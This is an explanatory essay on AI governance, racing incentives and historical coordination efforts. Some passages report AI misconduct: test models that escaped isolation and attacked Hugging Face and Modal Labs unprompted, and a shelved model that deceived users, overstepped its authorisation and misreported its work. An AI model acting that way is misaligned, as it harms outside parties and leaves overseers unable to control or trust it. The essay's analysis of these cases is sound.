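# Who should govern the development of advanced AI, and can coordination among its developers steer it well?

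## Who decides how advanced AI is developed today?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, come from a handful of companies that train very large models at great expense and sell access to them. Governing the development of these systems means making enforceable decisions about what developers build, how fast, with what checks, and who may use the result. Public agencies make such decisions for aircraft and medicines, but AI companies make most of them themselves, and people inside and outside the industry disagree about whether that should continue. Some want governments to take over the main decisions. Others hope for coordination, in which developers or states each accept a limit or duty on the understanding that the others will too.

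A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through Google DeepMind) have the strongest publicly available models. Meta competes with them, as does xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are some months behind. They mostly release open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run because the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are published.

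There is no agreed cutoff for "near." *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early policy paper that OpenAI published on its website, defined frontier models by danger instead of rank, as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The choice of definition matters most for the open-weight developers. A model well behind the leaders doesn't count as frontier when models are ranked by capability, but it does under a test of danger if the leaders' models were already dangerous when they were at that level.

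### From buying chips to setting terms

Training starts with computing power, or compute, which requires very large numbers of specialised chips and data centres to run them in. Management decides how much to buy, but it needs other people's agreement more at this stage than at any later one. Investors have to supply the money, except at a company like Google that can draw on the profits of an older business. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (summer 2026), the AI build-out is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, influence which developers get chips first. The US government restricts which chips Chinese developers can buy. Any of these parties can speed a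 developer up or slow it down, but they do not usually choose what it trains.

A developer's management controls the training run itself. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing this work. The company's models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and an upcoming model called Astra showed early signs of a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones. It presented the pause as its own choice, set the length, and judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough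 to resume.

No US statute requires a developer to get permission before training a model. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei listed the state laws his company had supported in California, New York and Illinois, and classed them all as transparency legislation. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but leave the decision to train with the developers.

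Developers usually use a trained model internally, to write software and run experiments, before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Customers have no influence at this stage because there is no product yet for them to reject, and governments depend largely on what the developer tells them.

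Outsiders can be harmed even before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated environment during testing. Staff had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Axios reported that the computing company Modal Labs was also a victim. Neither company was a customer for these models, and the risk to them did not come from a decision to release the models.

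OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's procedure for releasing models. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework ties safeguards to capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

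OpenAI wrote these levels, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger controls.

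Governments have more influence over the release of AI models than over earlier stages of development. Axios described the Trump administration as taking on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper after Anthropic revealed, in April 2026, that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Developers are also subject to some laws. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's transparency act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But Amodei asks in his essay for the US government to have the power to block releases that outside testing shows to be unacceptably risky, which suggests that it does not clearly have that power now.

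A developer that offers a model through a website or a paid API keeps control of it. The developer sets the price, forbids certain uses, watches for abuse and can cut off access. Customers can take their business elsewhere, and the largest can negotiate. A developer that releases a model's weights can attach a licence, but it cannot recall the copies, and a user with modest skill can often train the safeguards away. *Frontier AI regulation* warned that misuse of a released model is hard to prevent and that its capabilities are hard to contain. After the release, the developer has little left to decide, and the power to set terms passes to whoever hosts or runs the copies.

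### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released weeks earlier. The company had planned to add the new model to ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed the newspaper's story. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

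Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the fullest public explanation. In a statement that IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) took from the *Washington Post*, Jain attributed the failure to problems with "staying within scope and authorisation" and with how the model reported its work to the user. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, described Jain's account more bluntly, saying that the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

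These faults matter more in an agent, a system that carries out steps on a computer, than in a program that only answers questions. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder of files needs it to leave the other folders alone, and needs to find out if it doesn't. The agent's own report is often the only convenient way to find out, so if the agent misdescribes what it did, the user may not learn that it changed other folders.

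As far as the reports show, OpenAI made every decision in the episode. Its researchers tested the model and raised the concerns, and the company set the standard for release and cancelled the launch. The capability levels in the Preparedness Framework would not obviously have required the cancellation. Jain's objections concerned the model's behavior, not its capabilities, and GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale at the Critical level in cybersecurity only weeks earlier. So even a reader who knew the public framework well would have had trouble predicting from it which of the two models would be released.

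Outsiders learned the outcome and a short reason for it only after a newspaper had the story. IANS gives no test scores and does not describe the tests. Neither of the two newspapers it drew on reported a new release date, and OpenAI had not said whether the model could ever meet its requirements. The announced decision concerned the October launch, and the agency's account leaves unclear whether OpenAI's own staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray quotes Jain telling reporters that the company wants development to be safe internally as well as when it releases a model to users, but that remark describes an aim, not what happened to this model.

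The case is decent evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety reasons. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI had set the right standard, since nobody outside the company could compare the model with it. On 16 November, seven weeks after OpenAI shelved the model, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the same month.

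### When AI systems build their successors

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building the next AI systems. According to Axios, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, and disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. AI research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting results, so the 80% figure does not mean that research runs five times as fast.

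OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated research. One sign would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other would be a full generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (the framework's example is four weeks), sustained for several months. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the second sign would take months to confirm. At one generation every four weeks, a company that waited three months to be sure would have built about three new generations of models.

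With most products, a dangerous design does little harm until somebody sells it, so a regulator who controls sales controls most of the danger. A model that speeds up AI research has its effect as soon as the developer's own staff use it. It can help produce a stronger model, which can help produce an even stronger one, before the public has seen any of them. Faults can also pass from one model to the next. If a model tends to exceed its instructions and misreport its work, engineers who use it to build and test its successor have to catch the fault in the work they delegated to it. Decisions to train a model and use it internally therefore take on much of the importance that release decisions used to have, and outsiders have the least control over them.

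Most existing and proposed rules still target the release of models. Amodei wants independent testers to check every model above a certain amount of compute for automated research ability, among other dangers, but the proposal gives the government power only to block or deter deployment. On the day the shelving became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier check, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation is based on the safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases of that rigour an aspiration for now. Its guidelines also leave developers to judge their own documents, unless a law or an agreement gives that job to someone else.

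### Power, competence and right

Arguments about AI governance often conflate three questions: who decides, who could decide well, and who has the right to decide. The first is a question of fact. In late 2026, the management of the frontier developers makes most of the decisions about training, internal use and release.

Whether the developers are the most competent to decide is harder to settle. Their staff know their models best and can act within days, as OpenAI did in August. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until they are no longer easy to manage. He also complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change beyond recognition. But these points favour the companies only if bad decisions come mostly from a lack of knowledge and speed. A developer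 also has a product to sell and rivals to beat, and someone who knows less but has no stake in the launch might judge a doubtful test result better.

Superior judgement would not confer a right to decide either, just as a surgeon who knows which operation a patient needs still has to ask. OpenAI's leaders seem to accept something like this. The company urges governments to establish "democratic governance" of frontier AI quickly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They considered the matter from the standpoints of business, the nation and humanity as a whole. The first suggests that customers and shareholders should decide, the second that governments should, and the third that everyone the technology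 affects should. IANS, writing for Indian readers, noted that people use ChatGPT and coding tools across borders while the developers decide which models to release. For example, an Indian programmer who would have used GPT-6.1 Astra in October had no say in its cancellation and would have had no say in its launch.

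## Can people who get involved early steer where AI goes?

Several of the people who founded frontier developers say they entered the field partly because they thought AI was dangerous. Building the thing one fears sounds odd, but there is an argument for it:

1. How AI turns out depends on the choices people make about it.
2. Early choices are hard to reverse.
3. The people who are present early make those choices.
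4. So careful people should be present early.

The argument also assumes that careful people know enough at the early stage to choose well, and that their involvement does not itself make matters worse. Its supporters rarely state either assumption.

Premise 1 is hard to deny when applied to how developers build AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is like a roll of dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. For example, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developer installs and how well it tests them. The premise is weaker when applied to whether a technology arrives at all. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that after news of nuclear fission spread in January 1939, three physicists in different places thought of a chain reaction within about a week.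 Removing any one of them would have changed little.

Individuals did affect the pace of the atomic bomb's development. Lyman Briggs, who ran the first American uranium committee, kept a crucial British report from his own scientists for five months. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered it, and got the Americans to act. Ord thinks people like these may have shifted the date of a working bomb by a year or more, but warns that such a list is biased towards people whose actions happened to matter. Someone deciding whether to join a field therefore can't count on having that much influence.

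### Ignorance early, entrenchment late

The best-known support for premise 2 is the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still change it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Companies, workers and customers have by then arranged their affairs around the technology, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

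Genus and Stirling relate entrenchment to lock-in, which the economist Brian Arthur modelled in 1989. Lock-in is a case of path dependence, where the outcome of a process depends on the order of early events. Suppose half of all buyers get 10 units of value from technology A and 6 from technology B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds one unit to its value. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first everyone buys their favourite. But if B gets more than four buyers ahead, even those who prefer A get more value from B, so everyone buys B from then on. A technology that is worse in the long run can win this way. A small push at the start can decide the result, but it has no effect once buyers are locked in.

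Both ideas support premise 2, but the first half of Collingridge's dilemma undercuts the conclusion. Early influence helps only if the people who have it know which direction to choose, and early on nobody knows much. Collingridge thought technical experts tended to be too optimistic and to serve the organisations that paid them. Instead of getting the right experts in at the start, he recommended making decisions that people could cheaply undo, keeping several options open, keeping fixed costs low, and spreading power among groups that could each veto a step. Frontier AI has most of the features he warned against, including high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

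But entrenchment is a matter of degree. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, compares Collingridge's dilemma with some forty years of later experience and finds it less of an obstacle than it sounds. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they acted, and still largely caught up. Civilian nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example of an uncontrollable technology, went on to have a good safety record because competent organisations ran a small number of plants and almost everyone agreed on strict controls. But catching up late works only if the damage done in the meantime can be repaired. The article places AI in its most difficult group, technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many activities with different risks, which makes it hard to write rules that target particular risks.

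How much anyone can know early also depends on how they learn. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which requires scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which requires only time. In their model, a technology is either good or bad, nobody is sure which, and a firm can scale it up but not back down. The firm has a stronger incentive to expand than society does, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. A regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how far its incentives differ from society's.

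Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale in each period that changes as evidence comes in. The cap stops the firm from going faster than society would want on the public evidence. If a firm more eager than society to scale up stays below the cap, it does so to keep its options open in case of bad news, which also benefits society. When there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive limit is the only policy with the best worst-case result that the regulator would never have reason to abandon midway. If the model is right, good control requires a regulator able to enforce the cap, but not well-meaning people inside the firm. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out competition with rivals.

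### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

People who get involved in AI early may hope to influence which technologies arrive before it, even if they doubt they can prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this strategy differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a watertight ban on anything with large commercial potential is probably impossible, but that people can affect how fast different technologies advance and in what order. He recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, arrive before engineered diseases.

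Protective technologies are hard to tell apart from dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that any division into useful and harmful subjects would "probably diffuse into nothing in a decade." In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be readier to strike first. Bostrom himself, in 2002, listed superintelligence among the technologies to pursue early, since it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that if AI helps attackers more than defenders, getting it early makes things worse, and he suspects that few people would now count it as protective.

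Nielsen also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if determined people get around it. Even sorting technologies correctly might not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on faster defensive technology, because the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction that AI might put within reach. Differential development works best when a technology's effects are already clear, as with fire-resistant building materials. When the long-run effects are disputed, it requires the foresight that Collingridge said was missing.

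### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists in Germany discovered fission, and saw at once that it could lead to a bomb. He took out a secret patent and, in 1935, suggested that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports his complaint that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late." British physicists thought his scheme unworkable and suspected that he wanted money from the patent.

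In early 1939 the urgent question was whether a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with his colleagues, and they asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

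At the end of March Szilard's group cabled a full proposal to Paris. Scientists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support.

Joliot-Curie refused. According to Weart, he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. His team also feared that others would publish first, making it harder for the team to raise money for nuclear power. An American press release had wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, so the secret already seemed to be out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official 1945 account, also attributes the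 refusal to an apparent American breach, a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. On 22 April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own reactor calculations and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper describing the route to plutonium. After Szilard pressed for secrecy at Columbia, Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. That June another physicist, Gregory Breit, asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks American physicists were censoring their whole field without government involvement.

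It is hard to say how much this achieved. Weart thinks the missing result might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Ord is less sure, because Soviet scientists did publish accurate figures in a prominent journal and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusion that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, though it was so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference. Szilard also helped interest President Roosevelt in the bomb. Ord credits the atomic scientists with foresight and some successes, but judges their efforts as "not obviously creating good effects overall."

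Premise 3 therefore needs weakening. Szilard was involved before anyone else, but a laboratory he could not control made the decisive choice. AI developers are just as exposed to a single holdout, who may also have money at stake and doubt that the others will keep their word. But the two cases differ greatly. In 1939 a physicist could withhold a vital fact by not publishing a paper. AI companies already keep much of their research private, but they reveal a great deal by selling a working product, because it shows rivals that such a product is possible. Ord counts the feasibility of the bomb among its most important secrets. War also changed minds about secrecy, which nothing has yet done in AI. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, accepted censorship in 1940 as German troops overran France, and said he would have opposed it six months earlier.

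### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists managed a pause in peacetime. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments, and researchers largely complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them later as the feared harms failed to appear.

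*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control was easy in this case because public agencies paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to their grants, and because the researchers belonged to a small community whose members knew each other. It is less clear, according to the article, that anyone exercised control well. So little was known about the danger that the risk assessment may have been closer to a ritual than to evidence, and the good outcome may have been luck.

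Asilomar is a better precedent for AI than Szilard's campaign in one respect, because its graded safeguards resemble AI developers' safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the biologists gave up some months of research when hardly anyone was selling the results. AI developers would give up revenue, and no funder has as much power over them as the National Institutes of Health had over university laboratories.

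### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders made a nearly pure version of the early-involvement argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman sent Elon Musk an email, later disclosed in their litigation, saying that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the most prominent AI laboratory, the year before. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit. Its announcement said that it aimed to benefit humanity without needing to earn a financial return, and that the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

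Dario Amodei and former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the company as a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it too fast. He argues that refusing would forgo AI's benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and that rushing would be reckless. The second part of the essay, from November, adds the aim of reducing the risk from every company's models as well as Anthropic's own.

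Amodei's means to that end is a "race to the top," competition that pushes developers to copy each other's safety practices. He stresses that the term does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and the public can oversee the industry better when it has detailed analyses of the risks. The most concrete part of the mechanism is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

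The mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he names neither the rivals nor the practices in these stories. Companies can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. Competition for recruits probably does most to spread practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a policy, since a rival can match those without giving up a launch.

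### The cost of adding a competitor

The main objection is that each safety-minded entrant has added a competitor and sped up the field. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, left to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each group could sincerely believe that it would be more careful than the existing companies. But a newcomer needs models near the frontier to have influence. Those models are very expensive, and raising the money usually means selling products, which puts pressure on other companies. ChatGPT, from a company set up to put humanity's interest first, led Google to rush out its own chatbot.

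Even safety research can speed up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Amodei among them, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. They presented it as safety work, and it later helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that people would pay for. So careful people, each with a defensible reason to join, may together have shortened the time available for the work they joined to do. This objection does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith, and the next section discusses why developers who want safety would still race.

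Amodei replies that other companies would have built powerful AI anyway, so Anthropic should be compared with a world in which it did not exist. He believes that world would be more dangerous. Nobody can observe that world, and how dangerous it would be depends partly on what Anthropic's founders would have done instead. They might have pressed for the same practices inside OpenAI.

He also argues that slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment risks, whereas current models can teach them a lot. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, almost all the useful learning came from doing and very little from waiting. That may be right about alignment research, but governments could have used those years to build the capacity to regulate. And by the time there was plenty to learn, investors and a good part of the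 stock market had come to depend on rapid progress, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He concedes that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, though he says it has at times given up revenue or part of its lead. Whether leading reduces risk overall depends on which effect is larger. If, for illustration, Anthropic's example cut the risk from the whole industry by a fifth and the faster pace raised it by a quarter, the effects would cancel, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. If so, a careful company could stay somewhat behind, keep part of its influence and do less to speed up its rivals.

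There is decent evidence that practices spread. Anthropic published the first major safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite all three developers' frameworks as signs that they widely want to buy time for safety measures. Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company followed it. The dates fit Amodei's account, but governments were also asking for such policies, so recruits and customers weren't the only influence.

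Access for outside evaluators is a more recent case. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them continuing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's pilot followed in November. Between the two, by Amodei's account, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI also had its own reason to act after the Hugging Face incident.

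## Why would developers who want safety still race?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two explanations for why two leaders can both want to slow down and still not do it, and they call for different remedies.

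### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Suppose developers A and B can each either take care, by spending time on tests and safeguards, or rush. The table shows A's payoffs in arbitrary units, and B's payoffs mirror A's.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take care | Take care | 3 | 3 |
| Take care | Rush | 0 | 0 |
| Rush | Take care | 4 | 2 |
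| Rush | Rush | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in what A gets by rushing while B takes care. In the prisoner's dilemma A gets 4, so whatever B does, A gets one more by rushing than by taking care. B is in the same position, so both rush and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by taking care. In the stag hunt, or assurance game, A gets less than 3, so A does best by copying B. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects his partner to chase a rabbit should chase one too. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both take care and one in which both rush.

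In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains by rushing even if it is certain that B will take care, so reassurance doesn't help. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine. A fine of 2 cuts A's payoffs for rushing from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, which makes care the better choice whatever B does. In the stag hunt, A will take care without a fine if it is confident enough that B will too. If A thinks B will take care with probability p, care is worth 3p on average and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so care is better when p is above one half. Inspections that let A see what B is doing may be enough to give A that confidence.

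Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that any change to payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round. Developers who mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma may therefore give up on an agreement that inspections alone could sustain. Those who mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt may sign an agreement that collapses as soon as someone sees an advantage in breaking it.

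Repeated play can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer threatens to rush forever if the other rushes once. With the payoffs above, rushing first gains one unit now and loses two in every later round, so it brings no net gain if each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs meet certain conditions. A revised version from November 2026 adds a proof of when such a threat can sustain cooperation. But the threat works only if rivals can detect a breach and there are later rounds in which to punish it. As Askell and colleagues note, very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played only once.

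Axios called the developers' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, but an August 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that this depends on the danger. Suppose that nothing happens if both sides pause, and that a side that builds superintelligence alone wins W with probability 1 − q and causes a disaster with harm D with probability q. Building while the other side pauses is then worthwhile only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD. Once q passes W/(W + D), the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does. That threshold is 50% if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The post reports that Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more.

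The worse it would be to lose to a rival, the more trust a pause requires, even though this harm does not appear in the formula. Take W = 1, D = 9 and q = 20%, with each side equally likely to win if both build. If losing has a payoff of −1, pausing is better when the other side seems at least 44% likely to pause. If losing has a payoff of −3, the threshold rises to 62%. So a developer who dreads a rival's victory can reasonably race even in a stag hunt.

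The two sides may also disagree about the risk, q. With D = 9, a developer who puts it at 20% would pause if the others did, but one who puts it at 2% would keep building either way. Nobody can then reassure the cautious developer, because its rival does intend to build. Persuading the rival that the danger is real would do more good than an inspection.

### How far the teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can give up any amount of safety. It can therefore show how much they would give up, which a game with only two choices can't. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its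 AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level s. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε, which has two effects:

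- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

No developer wants to change its safety level when the gain from doing so equals the loss, which happens when s·e/µ = 1/n. Solving for s gives µ/(n·e). Safety cannot exceed 1, so the equilibrium is s* = min(1, µ/(n·e)), which is the paper's result.

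When µ = 1, two teams with e = 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Five such teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, so its own shortcuts are less likely to matter. If the five teams mind a rival's success only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%.

The safety cuts don't even help the teams that make them. All five teams make the same cut, so each still has a one-in-five chance of winning. With e = 1, each team's expected payoff would be 0.2 if everyone were completely safe, but in equilibrium it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because the winner has only a 0.2 chance of avoiding disaster.

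A larger µ makes the race safer because shortcuts then matter less relative to the natural differences between teams. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology. They see more hope in lowering enmity through trust, shared discoveries or common aims, and in merging teams. Mergers would also leave fewer people in control of AI, a drawback the model leaves out.

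### The danger of knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

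Ignorance is safest in every row. When everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e = 0.5. If the leader were completely safe, the second team could win by dropping its own safety just below 0.8, and it would gain by doing so. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.4 to remove that incentive. The second team would then have to drop to 0.2 to overtake it, and its expected payoff of 0.2 would equal what it gets by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). A team with a large lead can be cautious, but close races are common, and the leader in a close race takes very large risks.

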